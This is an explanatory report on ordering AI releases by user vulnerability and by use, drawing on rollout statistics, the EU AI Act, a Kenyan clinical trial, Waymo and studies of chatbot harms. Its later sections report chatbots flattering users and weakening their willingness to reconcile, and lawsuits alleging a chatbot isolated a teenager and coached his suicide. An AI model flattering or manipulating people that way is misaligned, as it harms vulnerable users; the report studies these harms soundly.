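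A company could avoid this by withholding a feature from a random share of users for several years. Suppose 2% of people develop insomnia each year without the feature and 2.5% with it. Researchers would need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

But this answer also weakens the case for wide release. The uncertainty in such a comparison depends roughly on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with and without the feature. Giving it to 900,000 people and withholding it from 100,000 therefore provides about as much information as doing the reverse, while exposing nine times as many people. Wide release has an advantage only for rare harms that hardly ever occur without the feature. If the feature causes such a harm in one user in 100,000, the wide release would produce about nine cases, compared with about one in the narrow release.

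So for common problems such as loneliness or poor sleep, the wish to learn justifies a large trial but not a launch to everyone. Supporters of a wide launch have to base their case on the benefits it would bring in the meantime.

### Staging by vulnerability

A company could keep the methods of gradual rollout but change the order in which groups get access. It might open a companion chatbot to adults, then to sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, and later to younger teenagers. Within each group it would still choose people at random, because volunteers might be healthier or lonelier than the rest. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a few cities can fail elsewhere because the test under-represented some of the later users. For the same reason, a good result in adults would justify only a small test in teenagers.

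The company would need separate results for each group. Google gives the example of a faulty update that causes errors in 20% of the requests it handles but receives only 5% of traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary variation. An average for all users can hide harm to teenagers in the same way, as it did in the earlier example of teenagers registered as adults. The company would also have to measure outcomes such as sleep, since thumbs-up ratings would not reveal them.

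A developer should write the stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a good result to defend yet. A rule might pause access for teenagers if those with the chatbot slept ten minutes less on average than those without it, or if too few answered the survey to show whether they did. After April 2025, OpenAI moved in this direction by promising to block launches over bad model behaviour even if user tests looked good.

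Checking more groups on more measures produces more false alarms. Five groups and four measures make 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing each at 0.25% would lower that to about 5%, but the insomnia study would then need about 26,000 people in each group instead of 14,000. A company might reasonably accept more false alarms for children, because a mistaken pause would mean losing access for some weeks, while a missed harm could be permanent.

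Someone other than the company could choose the early users and apply the rules. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. That proposal concerns audits of new models, but a board with experts in child development could also decide when to admit the next age group.

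The length of each stage should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. Google advises engineers to run a canary (a trial release to a small share of users) for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work. They can't judge a six-hour video-processing job after ten minutes. For a chatbot that might stop pupils from learning to write, the equivalent is at least a school year. The company could fix dangerous replies during that time but would have to leave the features under study unchanged. For slower harms, it would need reliable early signs, or it would have to accept that the next group is part of the experiment.

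Sequencing deployment by user vulnerability works only if the company knows which group each user belongs to. In June 2026, Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it had to shut out everyone. A company that cannot tell a fourteen-year-old from an adult would likewise have to shut out everyone or let the fourteen-year-old in.

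## The case for ordering uses instead of people

A company that cannot tell a fourteen-year-old from an adult still knows what it built its product to do, so it could order its releases by use. On this view, companies should first release AI for tasks where people notice mistakes and undo them quickly, and later for irreversible decisions. Marking practice quizzes would come before marking final exams, and helping someone fill in a benefit claim would come before deciding the claim.

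Suppose a program marks 10,000 quizzes and decides 10,000 benefit claims, and gets 2% of each wrong, which is 200 mistakes in each job. If teachers and pupils spot 190 of the quiz mistakes within a week, pupils lose marks that don't count on the other ten. If the benefit mistakes are all wrongly refused claims and only a quarter of those claimants appeal, 150 people never get money they are owed, and some of the other 50 may lose their homes before they win. The harm differs because of what the program is used for, and the claimants' ages make little difference.

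### What the EU's AI Act does

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts part of this idea into law by placing most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Others are stand-alone systems in listed fields such as education, employment, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

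The European Commission can add uses to the list. Under *Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act, a new use must belong to a field already on the list and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, and four of them bear directly on deployment order:

- whether the people at risk are in a vulnerable position, for example because of their age, knowledge, circumstances or lack of power
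- whether they can reasonably opt out of the outcome
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- how far the system acts on its own, and whether a person can override it

The other seven are the system's purpose, how widely people use it, the data it handles, the harm it has already done, how far the harm could extend, the likely benefits, and the protection other EU laws provide.

Under the reversibility criterion, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule is strict, but it cannot be used to rank such outcomes by how reversible they are. For example, a rash that clears up in two days and a fatal misdiagnosis both damage someone's health, so neither counts as easily reversible.

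None of the criteria covers how long a harm takes to appear. The Commission must consider reports of past harm and significant concerns about future harm, but a harm that takes five years to appear cannot be reported before then. The listed fields also omit companionship, so the Commission probably could not add companion chatbots this way, however dangerous they proved.

Two other parts of the Act concern people as well as uses. Article 5 bans AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Oxford CCAI's *Roundtable at 5Rights IGF Panel* warns that some risks to children may fall below this threshold and still lead to harmful experiences. Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to consider whether those systems are likely to harm people under 18 and, where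 appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Makers do not have to give these groups access later than anyone else.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 9.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
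| Duties for high-risk uses in the listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design changes significantly. An insurer could therefore keep using an old system indefinitely without these protections.

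Classifying a use as high-risk also doesn't determine when it should begin. A company that met all its duties could launch software on the same day for marking practice essays, marking final exams and choosing university applicants. It would not have to learn anything from marking practice essays before starting the other two.

The Act comes closer to staged release with its regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. Every EU country must have access to one by 2 August 2027. But to put uses in order, a regulator would need a further rule, such as requiring a year of good results in marking practice essays before the same software could mark final exams.

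### Half the clinicians first

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a medical AI tool, in steps. The tool checks clinicians' notes for mistakes and suggests corrections, but the clinicians make every decision. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year instead of a medical degree.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2024 Penda released a version of its decision support tool that gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's own quality team then checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough notes to assess.

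Outside reviewers found more harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The doctors found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Penda's team had found none in 99 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the chance of that would be about 0.03%, so the two groups probably had different standards for harm. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians apparently stopped fewer than half. In 118 other cases, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their own first notes.

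In January 2025 Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda then randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. The tool ran in "shadow mode" for the others, recording its advice without displaying it.

During the first month, which was for practice, Penda found that the tool was too slow when many clinicians used it at once, and that clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. It sped up the software, and from March it coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool during the practice month, a difference that could easily have been chance, and 13% lower afterwards. A company that judged the tool on its first month would therefore have underestimated it.

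For the comparison, 108 doctors rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A second study, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), started four days after the first ended. It also randomly assigned clinicians, but its main question was whether patients got better.

| | Rollout | Later trial |
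|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January–18 April | 22 April–16 July |
| Clinicians with the tool | 57 | 52 |
| Clinicians without it | 49 | 51 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference |
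| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The tool improved the notes but did not clearly improve patients' health. The trial was large enough to detect whether the tool halved treatment failures, but not whether it reduced them slightly. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

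Penda's safety checks were more thorough than those for most chatbots. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths, one in each group, and the tool had produced red alerts about both patients. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician never saw the alerts because the tool was in shadow mode. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool had recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw that advice, because the tool did not yet display red alerts reliably.

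Shadow mode lets an organisation test software before it affects anyone's care. But hiding the software's warnings becomes hard to justify once they are urgent and mostly sound. In the later trial, Penda switched the tool off for the comparison group. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions or deaths to the tool.

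Penda did not make children wait for the tool. About a quarter of the visits in the rollout were by children aged four or under, and 38% of the patients in the trial were under 18. This was reasonable because a sick child needs a diagnosis now and the software reached the child only through a clinician. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician named Njeri credited the tool with catching a child's condition that she "would have missed on any other day." One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a child's condition could be missed without the tool.

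The trial excluded people who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity, so it provides little evidence about patients with dementia. Fourteen days was too short to learn whether clinicians would come to depend on the tool and lose their own skills, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise. During the rollout, however, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes.

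### Robotaxis, from employees to teenagers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, phased in both the kinds of rides it offered and who could take them. Its first riders in the Phoenix area had a specialist on board in 2017, according to Waymo (2021). It opened driverless rides there to the public in October 2020.

Waymo then repeated the process in San Francisco and Downtown Phoenix. In San Francisco, selected members of the public called Trusted Testers began riding in 2021. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) announced the first rides there without a human driver, which were for employees only. In Downtown Phoenix, employees would ride first, with a specialist behind the wheel, and Trusted Testers would follow. Waymo opened the San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, after gradually admitting people from a waitlist that nearly 300,000 had joined (Waymo, 2024).

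Waymo did not let teenagers ride alone until July 2025, almost five years after it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Its rider rules already let minors travel with an adult. Waymo limited the first teen accounts to 14- to 17-year-olds in the Phoenix area and linked each one to a parent's account (Waymo, 2025). A few families had tried the accounts early. The company later offered them in Nashville from age 13 (Waymo, 2026).

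Putting adults first makes more sense for robotaxis than for chatbots, whose replies depend on who is talking to them. A car that runs a red light is about as dangerous to a sixteen-year-old passenger as to a thirty-year-old, so millions of miles with adults reveal a lot about a teenager's risk of a crash. In the worked example, d would be close to 1. Adult rides reveal less about how a teenager copes alone when the car stops somewhere unfamiliar. Waymo responded by training support staff to help teenagers and contact their parents.

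Waiting also left some teenagers in more danger if Waymo's cars are safer than teenage drivers. Waymo points out that road crashes are the leading cause of death among American teenagers, but its 2025 announcement included no safety results for teenagers riding alone.

Waymo's order of access also applied only to passengers. Seven-year-olds in Phoenix were crossing roads used by driverless cars years before sixteen-year-olds could hail one, and nobody asked the younger children's parents for permission.

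### People who cannot refuse

Many other people encounter AI without choosing it. A pupil must use the software a teacher assigns, a benefit claimant must accept the agency's system or give up the money, and a parent under investigation for neglect cannot switch to another child-protection agency.

People who are free to stop using a product can limit the harm it does to them. Suppose a product does a little damage each month, and half the people it is harming notice and stop using it each month. On average they use it for two months. If a school requires the same product for a ten-month year, every affected pupil uses it for all ten. The difference disappears if nobody notices the harm, because then the people who are free to stop keep using it too.

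Two systems simpler than today's AI show how much detectability matters when people cannot leave. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set the grades that decide university places. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had assessed. Every pupil saw the result on the same morning, and the government abandoned the formula four days later, though some pupils had already lost their places. In Australia, a government scheme called Robodebt averaged people's yearly income to calculate whether they had received too much in benefits. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, who received their letters separately and often had no old payslips to prove their case. It used this method from 2016 to 2019.

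These cases support delaying compulsory use until volunteers have tried a system and people can appeal its decisions. But results from volunteers may not carry over, because people who volunteer to have software decide their benefit claims may be those with simple claims and good records, with the hardest cases arriving only when the system becomes compulsory. Delay can also hurt claimants. If families wait six months for a payment because the agency is short of staff, software that approves sound claims in a day is worth having early.

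An agency could instead order the decisions within one use. It might run the software in shadow mode first, then let it advise staff, and then let it approve claims but never refuse them. A wrongly approved claim costs the agency money, some of which it may recover, while someone wrongly refused could lose their home. The advisory stage does not guarantee safety, since Penda's clinicians let more than half of the harmful recommendations into their final notes, and a benefits officer with a hundred files to clear may do worse.

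Child protection has no equally safe first step. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. If a family's score is too high, the parents may face a needless investigation and, in the worst case, lose their child, while a score that is too low may leave a child with someone who is hurting them. Both mistakes can do permanent harm, and no family can opt out. There is a strong case for deploying these uses last, after testing them on past cases, though a county that waits still relies on overworked staff who make both kinds of mistake.

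The EU's timetable follows the opposite order. People subject to older systems in public authorities may not get the AI Act's full protection until August 2030, more than two and a half years after that protection begins for new systems in the same fields.

### When one chatbot has every use

Ordering uses is easiest when each product has only one use. A general chatbot has many, and one conversation can move from homework to health to companionship within ten minutes. The AI Act handles this poorly because, under Article 7, a system's purpose depends on what its maker writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Bernstein makes a similar objection to American device law.

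One reply is to build separate products. A maths tutor that discusses only maths could reach schools long before a chatbot that discusses everything. But a pupil may tell the tutor that they want to die, so even a narrow product needs a safe response to a crisis, and its maker has to test some uses it never intended to offer.

Another reply is to sort messages automatically and open one subject at a time. Anthropic already does something like this when Claude Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to a weaker model. Suppose 2% of a million messages concern health or emotional distress, and a classifier blocks 95% of these but also 3% of the rest. It would block 19,000 sensitive messages and miss 1,000. It would also block 29,400 harmless ones, about 61% of all the messages it blocked.

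Companionship is even harder to detect, because it can develop through conversations about any subject. A pupil who asks a chatbot for help with history every night for a year may come to depend on it for company, even if no message mentions loneliness. An AI developer could look for patterns over weeks, or restrict features such as memory, as New York's law does for minors.

Separating uses works better when the software takes actions. A company can let a chatbot draft an email in January, send it after the user approves in March, and send it unaided in September. The company controls each step, because the chatbot cannot send anything without access to the user's email account. The same method would let software recommend benefit payments before it is allowed to make them. Staging actions this way does nothing about harm that comes from conversation alone.

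Starting with uses where people correct mistakes quickly can also overlook harms that don't come from mistakes. Homework help seems an ideal first use by this standard, because teachers can correct wrong answers. But a pupil may never learn to write if the AI drafts good essays for them, and counting errors would not reveal that harm.

Adults who can already write hardly face this danger, so a company could decide separately for each use which groups get access first. It could open essay drafting to adults before children, while offering children hints and comments on their own work from the start. The company would again need to know which users are children.

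## What use so far shows about lasting harm, delay and age

Each proposed deployment order makes assumptions about how soon harms from chatbots appear, whether they end when use stops, and whether adults suffer them too. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so a child who began using it that day at age ten was fourteen by December 2026. Four years is long enough for harms that take weeks or months to appear, but a harm that takes five years could not yet have appeared in anyone who started with ChatGPT.

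### Crisis and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their allegation that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from the people close to him and become his suicide coach. According to their complaint, he had started using it for schoolwork about seven months before he died.

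The court dismissed Garcia's case without a trial in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle covered several families, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

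The Raines' case continues in a San Francisco court, which is handling it together with others. In August 2026 the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described a more recent claimant, the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon.

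OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Even if a court accepted all of this, it would still have to decide whether the chatbot made things worse for a boy who was already at risk. A deployment order based on vulnerability should protect users like him most.

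State governments have joined the families in suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. Their examples go beyond suicide to dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and harm to critical thinking. No court has yet ruled on whether these accusations are true.

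Many of the people in these lawsuits are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the five people whose deaths figured in the original request to combine the cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. These ages suggest that a company monitoring its adult users would have seen something wrong, but they can't show whether teenagers face more danger than adults, because lawsuits are not a random sample.

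An even earlier warning came in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. Sewell Setzer died eleven months after the report, and Character.AI had stayed open to teenagers in the meantime.

This kind of harm is easier to trace in a single case than in statistics. A few extra deaths, like the extra cases of insomnia in the earlier example, would rarely stand out from normal variation. But chatbots keep a record of every conversation, so an investigator can read one and see whether the chatbot discouraged a teenager from telling a parent.

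OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users showed each of three signs of distress. For each sign, OpenAI tested an updated model against the previous version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million users | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, before and after the update |
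|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 27% and 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 50% and 97% |

These figures indicate how many people in crisis a chatbot might reach, but they don't measure how many it harms, since people may already be in distress when they turn to it for help. OpenAI warns that the categories overlap and that its detection system has to produce some false alarms to find enough real cases. For example, suppose 0.05% of users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the system flagged 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users in total, and about three in seven of those would be false alarms.

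OpenAI didn't break down the estimates by age, although that breakdown would be the most useful information for deciding when to admit teenagers. The large improvement in the replies supports the claim that companies can correct this kind of fault quickly. But the clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71–77% of the time, and nobody followed the users to see whether they recovered.

### Dependence, loneliness and flattery

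Dependence on chatbots is better studied in adults than in children. In March 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two linked studies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotion in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average for all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most likely to become dependent.

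The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a randomised trial led by Cathy Mengying Fang at MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They divided them into nine groups of about 109 people, combining three ways of using ChatGPT (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject).

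By the end, the participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it than the others. Compared with text, the voices seemed to help at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot, but participants decided how long to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes over the month could have had other causes. It ended after 28 days, so it doesn't show whether the dependence would have faded once people stopped using the chatbot.

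A study of Chinese adolescents gives some reason to think that distress leads to dependence on AI more than the reverse. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, averaging about 13 years old. About 17% were dependent on AI at the first survey and 24% at the second. Adolescents with mental health problems at the first survey were more likely to be dependent at the second, but those who were dependent at the first were not more likely to develop mental health problems. The study covered AI in general rather than companion chatbots, and it could easily have missed a harm that takes years to develop.

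Companions may also help, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Companions could still do harm later, just as a glass of whisky can help someone fall asleep tonight but will probably worsen their sleep if they rely on it every night. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to go without companions, and measure loneliness both after a conversation and a year later.

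Flattery can affect people much sooner. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than the people did. In one experiment, 800 adults discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

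The effect appeared after a single conversation, so a company could test for it in adults in an afternoon. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because it measured what people said they were willing to do, and someone who refuses to apologise may change their mind a few days later. But the effect might be an early sign of the slower harm that Bernstein fears. If a flattering chatbot makes an adult less willing to repair a friendship today, it is reasonable to suspect that years of flattery would leave a teenager with less practice at repairing friendships, though only a longer study could confirm this.

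### Learning

The best evidence of harm to children comes from an experiment at a school in Turkey, which Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without help. During the practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers.

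| | Practice score compared with pupils without AI | Exam score without AI, compared with the same pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Practising with the ordinary chatbot would have lowered an exam mark of 60 to about 50. Many pupils had used it to get the answers. They did not think they had learned less, and their practice scores had risen by almost half, so neither asking them nor checking those scores would have revealed the problem.

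The harm showed within 90 minutes, as soon as the pupils lost access. The experiment didn't last long enough to show whether they caught up afterwards. A pupil who misses one topic can usually learn it later, but it would be much harder to make up for five years of practice done by a chatbot. The tutoring version's result suggests that a company can avoid much of this harm without making children wait, and it fits the trials in which supervised AI tutors improved pupils' results.

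Williams and Scurrell argue that the evidence on handing mental work to machines comes from adults, and that nobody has extended it to people still learning the skill. The Turkish experiment partly fills that gap for maths, and researchers have since found much the same in adults learning something new.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work.

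Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) tested whether the loss lasts. The study included 120 undergraduates, half of whom had studied a subject with ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the others. The harm therefore lasted after the studying ended, though the students might well have caught up by studying the subject again.

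These results change the advice about releasing to adults first. A company can detect this harm in adults if it studies beginners. Adults who can already write reveal little about children still learning to, but a company that studied adults learning Spanish or programming would have found within weeks that people learn less when a chatbot does the exercises.

Adult beginners still differ from children. An adult learning Spanish already knows how to read, how to study and what it feels like not to understand something, while a seven-year-old is learning all of these at once. The studies of adults can show that the harm exists, but not how large it would be for a child who had never learned to work without the chatbot.

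### Social development

Far less is known about friendships. Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from studies that measured them only once. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, though surveys with narrower definitions found much lower figures. According to Williams and Scurrell, 80% of the companion users in that survey spent more time with friends than with AI, and 6% spent more time with AI.

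The teenagers in the 6% may have given up their friends for a chatbot, or may have had few friends to begin with. A single survey can't distinguish these cases. Even with a second survey of the same teenagers, it would be hard to rule out that something else, such as moving to a new school, caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

A long study would help but would be slow. If researchers recruited ten-year-olds in January 2027 and followed them until they were eighteen, the full results would arrive in 2035. If a tenth of the remaining families dropped out each year, only 43% would still be taking part at the end. By then the chatbots of 2027 would be obsolete, and there might be hardly any children who had never used a chatbot to serve as a comparison group.

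Researchers could learn something sooner from New York's ban on features such as simulated emotion and flattery, which starts on 1 January 2027. They could compare teenagers in New York with those in New Jersey before and after that date. If time spent with friends rose by six minutes a day in New York and by two in New Jersey, the law might account for the extra four minutes. The comparison would fail if companies removed the features everywhere, or if most New York teenagers passed as adults. It also requires figures collected before the law takes effect.

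The same uncertainty applies to old age. Williams and Scurrell note that at least one state has given companion robots to isolated older people on a large scale. They consider it unclear whether the robots add to human company or replace it, and say that current evaluations were not designed to find out. An older person whose daughter visits less often because the robot seems to provide enough company may have been harmed without ever becoming dependent on it.

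No method can yet show how chatbots affect some parts of social development. Nobody has grown up from early childhood with a chatbot that talks fluently and remembers them, so nobody can say how such a person would manage a first job or a marriage. Studying adults can't answer this, because adults have already learned how to make friends.

### What happens when access ends

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. It limited these chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit, and ended them on 25 November. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories. The company also began using age checks to sort users into age groups. It called this a precedent for putting teenagers' safety first.

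Nolan reports that lawyers for families suing the company were less comfortable with it, because they worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. These lawyers had good reason to want teenagers off the platform, so their concern deserves to be taken seriously.

It is still unknown whether ending access harmed teenagers, because no published study seems to have followed them afterwards. Many teenagers wrote online that they were upset, but these posts can't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted. Teenagers who felt relieved, or who forgot about the app within a week, had less reason to post.

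Earlier experience with adults pointed to the same danger. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role play from its companions. De Freitas and colleagues analysed users' reactions in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* and found that many felt their companion had become a different person and mourned the old one. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed later that year, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death*. Some hardly minded, while others grieved as they would for a person. When OpenAI launched a newer model in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

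Adult use gave warning that people can be hurt when a companion chatbot disappears. It didn't show how long the hurt lasts, or whether teenagers recover faster than adults, because they have school and new friends, or more slowly, because the chatbot had been their main source of comfort.

Character.AI could have measured the effects of losing access by ending it on different dates. It could have randomly chosen half of its teenage users to lose the chats in November and the other half to lose them in January, then asked both groups in December how they were sleeping and whether they were seeing friends. Any large difference would probably have come from losing access. The second group would have had two more months of whatever harm the chats do, so the company would have needed to exclude anyone in immediate danger and offer help to both groups. Even so, the evidence would have justified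 the delay because every later recall could have used it.

Such a study would also have to check whether the teenagers stopped using companions altogether, because someone who loses one app can sign up for another the same evening. If most switched apps, researchers could learn little from the loss of Character.AI about what happens when teenagers give up companions.

The worked example assumed that a company could withdraw a harmful chatbot from children without hurting them further. If withdrawal itself added 20 to the harm, launching to children immediately would be worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 120 − 20) = 5 instead of 7, while waiting for the adult results would still be worth 9. The danger of withdrawal is therefore a reason to wait longer before giving children access. It is a poor reason to keep a harmful product available, because more children would come to depend on it, but it is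 a reason to warn them before the withdrawal and give them someone to talk to.

### What incident reports show about children

The largest collection of cases involving children is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so. Most came from an OECD database. The incidents involve many kinds of AI, including chatbots, video recommendations and robotaxis. Two researchers classified each incident by the main harm to the child and the main thing that went wrong.

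| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Share of all 1,331 |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity, mostly sexual images | 475 | 36% |
| Psychological harm | 409 | 31% |
| Loss of freedom or rights | 135 | 10% |
| Physical harm | 85 | 6% |
| Loss of privacy | 75 | 6% |
| Other | 40 | 3% |
| Not clear from the reports | 112 | 8% |

A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images of children or their sexual exploitation. In many of these, the child had never used the AI. In 2023, for example, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls they knew into fake nudes, and shared them. Those girls would be protected only if the app refused to make such images for anyone, because an adult could still use it against them if children had to wait for access.

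It should have been easy to foresee that someone would make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, because adult women had already been targeted. In 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to make such pictures of women, and its maker withdrew it within days after a public outcry.

The psychological harms included 79 cases of compulsive use, 69 of self-harm and 66 of worsening health. Among incidents of all kinds, Jiao and colleagues judged that the main problem in 146 was that people relied too much on an AI or were misled by its humanlike manner.

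Reporters and courts notice dramatic events, so we can't conclude that sexual images are four times as common a problem as compulsive use. Suppose AI sexualises 1,000 children and makes 10,000 dependent, and the press reports 30% of the first group and 1% of the second. A database would then contain 300 cases of sexualisation and 100 of dependence, even though dependence was ten times as common. Jiao and colleagues say their own figures probably undercount harms that build up slowly and in private.

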